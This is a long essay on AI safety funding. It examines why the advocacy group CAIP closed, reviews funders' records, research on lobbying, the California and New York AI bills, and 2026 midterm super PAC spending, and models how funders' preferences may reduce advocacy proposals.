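None of the funders had a specific criticism they could share with Green-Lowe. He said he would probably have accepted the decision if someone had told him whom CAIP had offended or why its proposals were unrealistic. Specific criticisms evidently existed, since the former employee later heard some.

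CAIP's own problems and the loss of a trusted founder probably account for most of the sudden fall in support. The high bar explains why nobody paid to give a more experienced team another year. Nobody in these conversations told the former employee that CAIP had done more harm than good. They may have held back out of politeness, but if they didn't, fear of backfiring is a poor explanation for this closure.

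### Funders' records on advocacy

The former employee's review of public grants in September 2025 is now out of date, and it left out some advocacy even then. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's record is the easiest to check because the fund publishes the amounts. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $516,000 for Encode and $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which promotes state bills. It also lists $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute, paid through a charity that hosts it.

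According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, AI received 86% of the round's money, or about $29.5 million. The first three groups together received 5.7% of that, or 11% with the AI Policy Institute included. Both shares are well above the 2.5% estimate for the whole field, although these groups also do some research.

The fund's evaluators disagreed about advocacy. Applications went to a main panel and two smaller ones with special interests in freedom and fairness. The freedom panel recommended $504,000 for Encode, while the main panel recommended only $12,000. Evaluators discussed the applications with each other, so the main panel may have recommended less because it expected the freedom panel to fund Encode. Still, a group's chances of funding seem to depend heavily on who reads its application.

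The evaluators also supported a group with a radical demand. They recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, although most of this depended on MIRI raising matching donations. Nearly all of it came from the freedom panel rather than the main panel, whose members included MIRI's president.

An advocacy group's legal form may become a bigger obstacle to funding. Green-Lowe reported in 2025 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to limit its funding of 501(c)(4)s. For 2026, the fund requires non-profit applicants to have charity status or a sponsor that has it. Taken literally, this rule would exclude a 501(c)(4) that applies without a sponsor.

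Open Philanthropy instead concentrated its support on Americans for Responsible Innovation, with large grants for both the group's 501(c)(4) and its charitable work, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*. The group has experienced policy staff and its own research team. It also addresses present harms from AI and supports moderate measures, such as funding for voluntary federal standards, that CAIP considered too weak to be its own main focus. A cautious funder could back the group with much less fear of a backlash.

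| Funder | Public record on advocacy |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation; set up a US AI policy team in 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Backed CAIP more than once; about $3.3 million for four other advocacy groups in 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | Has its own 501(c)(4); rarely funds others, but made a fairly large grant to Encode |
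| Longview Philanthropy | Listed no 501(c)(4) grants in 2025, but later said it had supported US policy advocacy that year |
| Long-Term Future Fund | No known 501(c)(4) grants by September 2025 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which split off from the Long-Term Future Fund | No sign of a move into advocacy by September 2025 |
| Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving | Excluded 501(c)(4) work as of September 2025 |

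Longview's case shows how misleading public lists can be. It described US policy advocacy as an underfunded priority that it had supported in 2025, but it sends reports on its private funds only to donors, so outsiders can't tell whether it gave advocates $500,000 or $20 million.

### What an Open Philanthropy employee said

While CAIP was still operating, a critic publicly asked Open Philanthropy to explain its thinking on advocacy. The critic asked for examples of projects it liked and projects it had rejected as harmful, and for its opinion of several groups, including CAIP, ControlAI and PauseAI. An Open Philanthropy employee replied at length but stressed that the views were personal.

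The employee agreed that Open Philanthropy had published less of its reasoning than it should have. It had held back because the political environment was increasingly hostile and openness could undermine the groups it worked with. The employee also liked some advocacy projects that Open Philanthropy shouldn't fund, partly because its bar for funding was higher and partly because it wasn't always the right funder.

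Open Philanthropy had already funded AI policy advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and by the policy analyst Sam Hammond. The employee said both were good at explaining policy ideas to the right people and understood the technical problems. A search for grants to 501(c)(4)s would miss work like this, which is another reason the 2025 review probably understated Open Philanthropy's support for advocacy.

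Above all, the employee wanted people to do the kind of advocacy they were good at. Someone with long experience in Congress should meet staffers, while a good writer might start a blog. The employee was very nervous about winning quickly with bad arguments, and wanted advocates to avoid misleading implications as well as false statements. The employee also wanted them to try to keep AI safety bipartisan and avoid alienating machine learning researchers or people who work on bias in AI.

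The employee's comments on particular groups were more mixed than one would expect from someone who simply preferred research. The employee approved of a protest at which campaigners gave Meta's staff copies of a research paper, but worried that activists calling for a pause sometimes exaggerate. ControlAI had attacked the voluntary policies in which companies promise safeguards for more capable models. The employee agreed that these policies were insufficient but thought that calling them counterproductive might discourage companies from adopting any.

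The employee thought CAIP was doing good work and improving quickly, though it didn't have much of a track record. Open Philanthropy still turned CAIP down in 2025, and the reply doesn't help explain why. It also gives no example of a proposal that Open Philanthropy had rejected as harmful. Applicants learned what one employee valued, but not how good a proposal had to be to get funded.

### Coefficient Giving's US AI policy team

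Coefficient Giving has since chosen Caleb Watney, who co-founded and helped run one of those early grantees, the Institute for Progress, to lead its work on US AI policy. He joined as managing director of public policy in July 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) praises his record of influencing policy and his ability to spot promising people and projects. Watney has also worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to centrist Democrats, and at two free-market organisations, the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center. This experience should help him judge whether a campaign can appeal to both parties.

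The new team could remove some of the reasons for a high bar. It is based in Washington and wants staff who know the city's AI policy groups, so it should be able to judge lobbyists better than researchers working elsewhere can. Coefficient Giving is looking for people who can build political coalitions that survive a change of government. It also wants grant-makers to decide which organisations are needed and then find or train founders for them, which might ease the shortage of skilled advocates.

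A successor to CAIP could still struggle to get a grant. Watney says philanthropy should make sure that well-vetted ideas are ready and that thoughtful people are present to debate the trade-offs. In its job advertisement, the team credits grantees with leading successful campaigns for housing reforms in New York and California, but it doesn't mention campaigning for a particular AI law, and neither does Watney in his announcement. It is unclear whether the team would support a group whose main purpose was to make audits of AI companies compulsory.

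## Whether advocacy changes policy, and when it backfires

Political scientists have studied for decades how often lobbying changes the law and how often it backfires, though hardly ever with AI bills. Most campaigns for a new policy fail, and money explains little about which ones succeed. Messages from constituents can change votes on issues that get little attention, but there is less evidence that lobbyists' briefings do.

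### Why most campaigns fail

People who write about lobbying tend to choose famous fights, which makes lobbyists look more powerful than they usually are. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this by asking Washington lobbyists what they had worked on most recently. They followed the resulting 98 issues, from trade with China to the rates paid to social workers in nursing homes, for about four years each. Sixty per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

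One of the failures was a campaign to repeal a 3% tax on telephone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported repeal, nobody organised against it, and only two members of the House voted no. The Senate had other priorities and ran out of time before the 2000 election. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone, and the bill died in committee.

Money can still matter despite the 5% figure. Wealthy groups often face other wealthy groups, so their spending partly cancels out. Many of them also won the policies they most wanted long ago and now lobby to keep them. A safety group might gain far more from its first million dollars than an oil company would from another million. Yackee (2010), who reviewed the book, wanted to know more about what does determine policy change.

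Baumgartner and colleagues found a strong bias towards existing policy. This makes it harder to pass a new AI law, but it helps safety groups when companies are the ones asking for change. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. State officials and child-safety groups had also opposed the moratorium, so AI safety groups can't take much credit. Still, they will probably win more often when they defend the states' right to regulate than when they ask Congress for audits.

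When a campaign did succeed, policy tended to change a lot. That fits Green-Lowe's case for preparing a bill years before Congress is ready to act.

### Experiments with legislators

Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire to test whether constituents could influence legislators. He randomly assigned 120 state legislators to a group whose constituents would email them or to a control group, according to 50CAN's guide for campaigners, *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023). Bergan (2023), in *Ask the expert*, estimates that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. Legislators received only about three emails each. The sample was small, however, and if each group had 60 legislators, a simple comparison between them would have a margin of error of up to 18 points.

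In 2011 Bergan and a colleague ran a similar experiment with all 148 Michigan legislators and an anti-bullying bill. A consulting firm telephoned constituents, described the bill and connected those who agreed to help to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, and 65 calls had no more effect than 22. Bergan (2015) warns in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that the effect would presumably be smaller on publicised and polarising issues. AI was arguably a little-publicised issue when CAIP started in 2023, but it no longer is.

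Lobbyists did worse than constituents in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), which reports experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. One lobbyist, a disabled veteran who knew many of the legislators, briefed randomly chosen members about veterans' bills, while a legislative staffer gave other members the same information. The staffer's briefings raised support for the bills by about 4 percentage points. The veteran's briefings had no detectable effect, and neither did messages about higher education from the other two lobbyists, who were professionals.

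These were demanding tests. The last experiment measured success by whether legislators tweeted their support, and nobody in either group did. The lobbyists contacted each legislator only once or twice a session, whereas CAIP's staff tried to see the same people every quarter. The experiments also measured public support for particular bills and budget items, so they would not have detected changes to early drafts, which were CAIP's clearest results. Still, the experiments are evidence against the idea that legislators will act once an outside group gives them good information. Legislators seem to trust the same facts more when their own staff provide them.

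Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether officials are more likely to meet people they know are donors. In summer 2013, a liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the members had donated to political campaigns, but only a random third of the requests mentioned this. When the request mentioned it, the member of Congress or chief of staff met the group 12.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% when it did not.

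Those percentages are eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127, so donors clearly got better access, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. They were only slightly more likely to get a meeting of any kind. The experiment also provides little evidence about effects on legislation, because only nine legislators went on to cosponsor the bill, the same share in each group.

*Writing Your Representatives*, an essay that applies this research to causes including AI safety, uses Bergan's results to estimate the cost of changing the outcome of a vote. The median estimate is $440,000 for Michigan's legislature, $3.1 million for California's and $58 million for Congress. The range for Congress is $4 million to $500 million. These figures depend heavily on how much volunteers' time is worth. The essay tentatively concludes that $58 million would be a good price for a federal version of California's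 AI law.

That conclusion relies on two small experiments in state politics, scaled up to Congress. It also assumes there will be a vote, but few AI safety bills in Congress get one. If a campaign had to spend its money before knowing whether a vote would happen, and one happened only a tenth of the time, each changed outcome would cost ten times as much.

### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

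Groups that want an AI pause often hope that their demands will make audits look reasonable, while more moderate groups fear that those demands will make everyone in AI safety look extreme. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). Participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate group in the same movement. The description of the second group never changed.

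In the animal rights version, participants read that the first group either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and doused delivery trucks with blood. Those who read about the radical tactics supported the moderate group slightly more. In a similar experiment on climate campaigners, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from about 69 points to 73. A radical demand, such as a complete end to eating animals, had no clear effect on support for the moderates.

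PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI make radical demands but mostly use ordinary tactics, such as books, briefings and peaceful protests. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that these three make moderate groups more popular, but they don't show that the three do harm either.

Radical tactics can also reduce support for the people who use them. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with the protesters' cause. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two later experiments. Radical protesters increased support for moderates in a British case about university catering, but in an American case about fracking they mainly reduced support for themselves.

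Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour a positive result, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. None of these experiments involved legislators, so they don't show whether one clumsy lobbyist can turn a senator's office against the whole subject.

Changing people's opinions won't necessarily make them act, either. 50CAN describes an experiment with 101,451 people on a climate group's email list. Some received an extra paragraph warning that climate change threatened their health or their food supply. The warnings made people more favourable to climate action, but signatures on a petition fell by 13% to 15%. A campaign that warns of human extinction from AI might have the same problem, although nobody seems to have tested this.

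### Why a single grant is hard to judge

Experiments like these can measure the effect of a phone call or an email, but donors usually pay for an organisation that does many things over several years. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue that nobody can reliably measure the effect of one such grant. They compare the American campaigns for health care reform and climate legislation, which both spent years building coalitions and plans. Health care reform became law in 2010 and climate legislation never reached the Senate floor, but the difference might have been mainly luck.

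A political campaign's opponents also learn, so a tactic that worked once may fail after they have copied it or found a way to counter it. Teles and Schmitt warn that even an early success can do harm by alerting opponents, and that a modest law can leave politicians feeling they have dealt with the problem.

They recommend that donors judge a whole portfolio of grants over a long period, expect many failures, and look for organisations that can adapt when circumstances change. This is sensible, but it relies heavily on the judgement of funders and the people they trust. A rejected group may never hear a criticism it can answer, as happened to CAIP.

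*Assessing Advocacy*, a later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, offers a more structured method, which is to rate a project on nine conditions, including good timing and effective champions. A funder could use such ratings to explain why it turned a project down, even if the ratings couldn't show whether the project would have worked.

### Three state AI bills

California's SB 1047 shows how the verdict on a campaign can change. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft and promote it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy.

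Much of the first two sponsors' money came from AI safety donors such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Open Philanthropy had given millions of dollars to the Action Fund's sister charity. The third sponsor belongs to a network that Chris Hughes, another co-founder of Facebook, helped start. The campaign's cost is hard to determine because California's lobbying reports don't break down each group's spending by bill.

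OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. Wiener weakened it in August 2024, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it applied to the largest models regardless of how people used them. He asked a group of experts for advice, and their final report in June 2025 emphasised transparency.

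Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice. Encode and the economic group were sponsors again, joined this time by the Secure AI Project, another group that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill.

State legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act, with help from Encode. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only after the sponsors accepted changes that brought it close to California's law.

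| Bill | Main requirements in the final text | What earlier versions included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits | A new state agency for advanced AI and broader powers to sue before any harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | A published safety plan, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers | Outside audits from 2030 | In force since January 2026 |
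| RAISE Act | A published safety plan and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and fines of up to $30 million rather than $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The two laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Several leading developers already published such plans voluntarily, so their behaviour may change little at first. CAIP's bill would have let officials block a release because an audit was inadequate, but neither law does. The campaigns clearly produced legislation, but how much it reduces the risk of a catastrophe is much less clear.

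At the end of 2024, a funder could reasonably have called SB 1047 an expensive failure, but a year later it looked more like preparation for SB 53, which gave Hochul a model for New York. Newsom might have signed a transparency law without the fight over SB 1047, though, and Wiener and Bores were unusually committed sponsors. Baumgartner and colleagues found that officials often lead campaigns and made up about 40% of the main advocates on the 98 issues they studied. An advocacy group that finds a legislator like Bores may achieve a lot, but the legislator deserves much of the credit.

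The state bills also helped create a well-funded opposition. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and other investors in AI set up a super PAC, Leading the Future, to support candidates who preferred a single, light set of national rules. Its first major target was Bores, who was running for Congress. This looks like the reaction that Teles and Schmitt describe, although companies with so much at stake would probably have organised eventually.

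### The 2026 midterm elections

Leading the Future copied a strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), the crypto group Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024 and talked about whatever mattered to voters rather than crypto. They spent $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, a senator sceptical of crypto. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said politicians from both parties were scared that the AI industry would do the same.

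That fear led two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, to start Public First, a network of groups that supports candidates who want stricter AI oversight. NDTV Profit reported that Public First had outspent its opponent by the end of the campaign.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
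| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races not yet called |

Public First's $63 million is somewhat more than the $50 million used in the middle estimate of advocacy's share of 2026 funding. Using $63 million instead would raise that share from 5.5% to about 6.2%. Fairshake and Elon Musk spent far more on the elections, at $166 million and more than $445 million respectively.

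The best-known contest was the June Democratic primary in Manhattan, which Bores lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million, almost a quarter of its total, supporting him. The attack ads hardly needed to mention AI. Early ones criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, which has contracts with the immigration authorities, although he said he had left because of that work.

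The two AI networks together spent more supporting Bores than opposing him, and a primary can depend on many other things, so his defeat doesn't prove that AI companies can remove a legislator who regulates them. Some people will still see it as proof, and it might discourage other legislators whatever caused it. But Wiener won a seat in the House with Public First's help, and so did Manny Rutinel, who was behind Colorado's AI law.

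The win rates are very weak evidence about either group's influence. Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Suppose 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight had a 40% chance. It had 41 winners, about as many as it could then expect even if its money made no difference.

Public First's record is just as hard to interpret. If each of its 17 candidates had a 45% chance of winning without its help, ten or more would still win nearly one time in five. Measuring its influence would require knowing how close each race was beforehand and how similar candidates did without the money.

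Public opinion was also moving toward Public First's position. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. A candidate who promised to regulate AI may have gained votes because of this mood, without help from a super PAC. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, thought members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money.

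Leading the Future's spending backfired in some ways. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation after many employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. The group also spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but came out in favour of state AI regulation.

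Even so, the group may get much of what it wants, because it mainly needs to stop or weaken bills. That is easier than passing them, especially since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Public First's ten winners are fewer than 2% of Congress. Both networks probably have better access to the candidates they helped, if Kalla and Broockman's result holds for spending on this scale. It will take at least one session of Congress to see whether that access changes the law.

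### Partisan division

Safety campaigns don't seem to have made AI a partisan issue among voters. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. They were more divided on whether they trusted the United States to regulate it effectively (54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats), but this probably had a lot to do with who was president.

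The clearest partisan reversal came on President Trump's first day back in office, when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. That fits the warning that support from one government can alienate the next, but Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders that day, so he may have had no reason specific to the AI order.

In the midterms, dozens of Democrats won after criticising technology companies, which could make regulation look like a Democratic cause. However, the two AI networks each backed candidates from both parties. Public First's included Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. There is little sign so far that advocacy has turned Republican voters against AI regulation. Its effect on Republican politicians is harder to judge, because their positions also depend on Trump and the industry's donations.

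A group can also make enemies within one party. One of the candidates Public First helped most was Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly beat a progressive challenger in her primary. One critic argued during the campaign that spending in such contests was turning potential allies on the left against AI safety, and also objected to Public First's support for conservatives who had made no real commitment to the issue. A group that supports both parties may struggle to avoid both complaints.

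### Attacks on donors and hidden money

Opponents have often attacked the people who fund AI safety groups rather than the groups' proposals. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said this gave a billionaire's favourite concerns too much influence over Congress. If legislators trust their own staff more than lobbyists, as Camp and colleagues found, such placements could be more effective than lobbying, which also makes them an obvious target.

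During the fight over SB 1047, critics pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had a stake in a company that might profit from mandatory safety checks. He gave up the stake. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk, asking about Encode's funding and its communications about SB 53. Encode's lawyer called this intimidation.

It is hard to show that any of these attacks changed a law. SB 1047 faced opposition that mattered much more than the complaints about Hendrycks, and SB 53 passed despite the subpoena. The attacks may have done more damage by making donors nervous. They also took up staff time, a bigger loss for a group of Encode's size than for OpenAI.

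Public First has made itself easier to attack by hiding some of its donors. Its main organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4), so it doesn't have to name them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported during the campaign that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. The only donor it had named was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, and voters could not find out who they were.

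Scripps News later reported that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Leading the Future also funds a 501(c)(4) that can hide its donors, but the super PAC itself discloses all its donors. The AI researcher Michael Cohen, one of Public First's disclosed donors, told Transformer that its arrangement seemed fairly standard, and many American political groups do use the same one.

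It is still an awkward choice for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Nothing suggests that it lost Public First's candidates many votes, and some donors may have good reasons to avoid publicity, such as a job at an AI company. But after Politico's articles, safety groups had reason to expect questions about their funding. Donors who can accept publicity could give directly to the super PACs, as Cohen did with his $500,000.

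## How funders' preferences could shape what gets proposed

A funder can only choose among projects that people propose or that its staff seek out. If past grants influence what people propose, funders may be partly responsible for a shortage of good advocacy proposals.

In the full argument, funders approve research more readily because they understand it better. Applicants notice, so they rewrite their advocacy ideas as research or don't apply. Advocacy groups that can't raise money close, and their staff find other work. Training programmes prepare people for the jobs that exist, which are mostly in research. Funders later hire grant-makers from among the people whose careers they funded. Meanwhile, funders receive few good advocacy proposals and conclude that advocacy has few good projects.

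A funder's preference for research reinforces itself only if it reduces the number or quality of later advocacy proposals, or leaves later grant-makers less able to judge them. A funder could favour research for 20 years without affecting what anyone proposes.

### From a preference to a shortage

Green-Lowe suspects that funders prefer research because of their backgrounds. Most AI safety grant-makers used to do research or something like it, so he thinks they appreciate it more easily and aren't acting in bad faith. Experience may not correct this preference, because nobody can observe how much a policy paper or a lobbying campaign has changed the risk of an AI catastrophe, whereas someone who pays for malaria nets can see whether infections fall.

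Grant procedures can add to the disadvantage. Julian Hazell (2026), drawing on his two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that a grant that seems obviously good to the specialist who investigated it may not seem so to the executive who has to approve it. The specialist then has to argue for it. An advocacy proposal therefore needs someone on the funder's staff who can explain politics to a colleague.

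Averaging scores can have a similar effect. At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers have scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average exceeded a threshold, which was at one time 2.9. A research project with three scores of 3 would pass, while an advocacy project with two scores of 4 and a 0 from a manager who couldn't judge it would average 2.7 and fail.

Funders' preference for research may also have begun with tax-law limits on funding 501(c)(4)s, or with worries about their reputations, rather than with taste. In her 2026 essay *stop donating to ai safety research*, Sophie Kim writes that the whole field has inherited a bias towards research as a result. One commenter objected that advocacy groups with charity status are also short of money. If so, tax law can't be the whole cause.

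Applicants can learn what funders want without applying. The Long-Term Future Fund once published 20 hypothetical grants it might make with budgets of different sizes. Green-Lowe noticed that most involved research and none was for direct advocacy. In its letter turning CAIP down, Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas, said an ordinary charity could develop them, and expressed doubts about the group's lobbying record. A founder who read that letter would sensibly propose a policy research charity.

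Grant-makers also reshape the proposals they receive. Hazell mentions asking applicants for a budget that expands one part of the work and shrinks another. This can improve a project, but applicants may also agree just to get the money. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* warns that people running projects try to please their funders, which does harm when they defer more than the funder wants or misunderstand its views. Such misunderstandings seem to be common. Muehlhauser once complained of a growing number of misconceptions about which AI projects Open Philanthropy funded and why. Advocates might therefore withhold proposals that a funder would have welcomed.

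Something similar happens inside AI companies. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee says the company's review of papers and blog posts affected which projects researchers were willing to take on. Records of rejected papers and grant proposals don't show this kind of effect, because they leave out projects that nobody started and proposals that nobody sent.

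Few advocates have other sources of income that would let them ignore funders' preferences. 80,000 Hours says much of the field's most influential work, including the campaign against the moratorium on state AI laws, relies on philanthropy. That campaign shows that donors do fund some advocacy.

When an advocacy group closes, the field loses contacts as well as staff. A former CAIP employee compiled its internal documents for anyone who wants to start a successor, but documents can't replace two years of relationships with congressional offices. CAIP's senior lobbyists had worked on other subjects before AI and could easily do so again.

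People who run training programmes have little reason to prepare students for jobs that don't exist. In a comment on Kim's essay, a British lobbyist with five or six years' experience reported finding only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in six to twelve months of looking. One job search is weak evidence, but such a person wouldn't appear on any funder's list of applicants.

Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people do AI safety grant-making full time. Funders tend to prefer to hire grant-makers who already know the field, and many of those people have worked at organisations funded by earlier grants. Because the group is so small, a few hires from other backgrounds could easily interrupt this part of the loop. For example, five former lobbyists would make up a tenth of a group of 50.

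The last step in the argument is a selection effect, a distortion caused by filtering the cases before anyone looks at them. Suppose 20 people could start an advocacy group and eight of them (40%) would be very good at it. The best have other options, so six of those eight don't apply, and neither do four of the other 12. The funder receives ten proposals, of which two (20%) come from very good founders. The funder would be right to think most of the proposals are weak, but would be wrong to judge potential advocates by them. Even an unbiased funder would approve a smaller share of these proposals than if all 20 people had applied.

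### Doubts about whether policy can work

Another commenter on Kim's essay argued that doubts about policy are self-fulfilling, because the less people believe AI policy can succeed, the less they invest in it, and the less likely it is to succeed.

Suppose a campaign for a bill has a 20% chance of success with $5 million and a 1% chance with $1 million. A sceptical funder gives $1 million and the bill fails, as the funder expected. But the failure is little evidence of what $5 million would have achieved, because the smaller campaign would almost certainly have failed whether or not the larger one had a real chance.

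Funders who expect advocacy to fail can cause that failure by withholding money only if a bigger budget would greatly improve a campaign's chances. Baumgartner and colleagues found that money explained little about which campaigns succeed, so low spending is probably not the main reason most of them fail. It is more plausible that withholding money matters when there would otherwise be no campaign at all. Sceptical funders also can't cause a campaign to fail this way if someone else pays for it. California, for example, passed SB 53 with help from groups that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported.

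### A simple model of the loop

Suppose funders receive 100 proposals, 20 for advocacy and 80 for research. If they approve 20% of the advocacy proposals (four) and 40% of the research proposals (32), advocacy gets about 11% of the grants.

Now suppose applicants partly adjust to what they have seen, so that advocacy's share of the next round's proposals is the average of its old share of proposals (20%) and its share of grants (11%), or about 16%. Two more rounds reduce it to 12% and then 9%. In general, if advocacy makes up a share *a* of proposals, its share of grants is 0.2*a* ÷ (0.2*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*)), and its next share of proposals is the average of the two.

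Equal approval rates would stop the decline but not undo it, so a funder that treats every proposal alike can preserve an imbalance that earlier funders created. If funders had approved 40% of all proposals from the start, advocacy would have stayed at 20% of proposals, but if they adopted equal rates only after its share had fallen to 9%, it would stay at 9%.

To reverse the decline, funders could reserve 20% of their grants for advocacy, or they could keep their old approval rates but recruit founders for four extra advocacy projects each round. The table shows advocacy's share of proposals under each policy.

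| Policy | Start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 20% of advocacy and 40% of research | 20% | 15.6% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Equal approval rates from the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Equal approval rates after the decline | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Reserve 20% of grants after the decline | 9.2% | 14.6% | 17.3% | 18.6% |
| Recruit four extra projects a round after the decline | 9.2% | 11.5% | 13.3% | 14.7% |

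A reserve will be harder to use well if funders wait. At the start, giving advocacy 20% of 36 grants would mean approving about seven of 20 proposals. After the decline, funders would need to approve seven or eight of only about nine advocacy proposals, probably including some weak ones. Recruiting founders avoids this problem only if staff can find four good ones every round. If they had done so from the start, advocacy would have stayed at 20% despite the unequal approval rates.

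The results depend heavily on how strongly applicants respond to past grants, which nobody seems to have measured. If advocacy's share of grants had a weight of one tenth, rather than one half, in determining its share of the next round's proposals, that share would fall only from 20% to 17% over three rounds. Even with a weight of one half, advocacy proposals would increase from 20 to about 74 if the total number of proposals doubled every round, although their share would fall to 9%.

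The model doesn't explain why funders approve research more often. Its arithmetic is the same whether they are biased or the advocacy proposals are worse.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Funders might prefer research because it does more good per dollar. They might want more advocacy but find too few people who can do it well. Or able advocates might apply but write poor applications.

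Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, argues that a typical application requires the applicant to work out what the field needs, design a project, and show that they can run it. A veteran lobbyist might be excellent at running a campaign but poor at explaining how it would reduce the risk from superintelligence. Researchers fill in the same form, but many have practice writing grant proposals.

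Each of these explanations looks like a self-reinforcing loop from the outside, because in each case funders support little advocacy and say they see few good proposals. Someone could tell them apart by examining rejected proposals, newcomers and the effect of new money.

| Explanation | Rejected proposals | New entrants | Response to new money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Independent political experts would rate many of them highly | Able people apply once funders make their interest clear | Steady funding brings more and better proposals after a delay |
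| Justified preference | Even the well-planned ones offer less benefit than the research that won grants | Able newcomers appear, but their projects still offer less | Advocates do more, with little extra reduction in risk |
| Shortage of able advocates | Sensible plans from inexperienced teams | Few able people appear, even after a clear invitation | Groups compete for the same people and salaries rise |
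| Weak applications | Capable teams with confusing plans | Experienced people do badly on paper and well in interviews | Little changes until applicants get help |

The loop is hardest to distinguish from an independent shortage of advocates, because the loop would also cause a shortage. Suppose a funder promises $20 million a year for advocacy. It would see few good applicants in the first year, whichever explanation is right. Over the next few years, experienced lobbyists should move into the field if unreliable funding had caused the shortage, but not if people with political skill rarely care much about AI risk. A one-year trial would be too short to tell, and its disappointing result might discourage the funder from continuing.

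More than one explanation can be true. A funder might have been right to prefer research in 2018, when hardly any legislators were interested in AI risk. If that preference then drove advocates away, the funder would have had fewer people to tell it that the political situation had changed.

Rejections also don't always reflect what funders think of a proposal. Hazell regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough get turned down or delayed because Coefficient had too few staff to evaluate them. This probably affects unfamiliar kinds of work most, since they take longer to evaluate.

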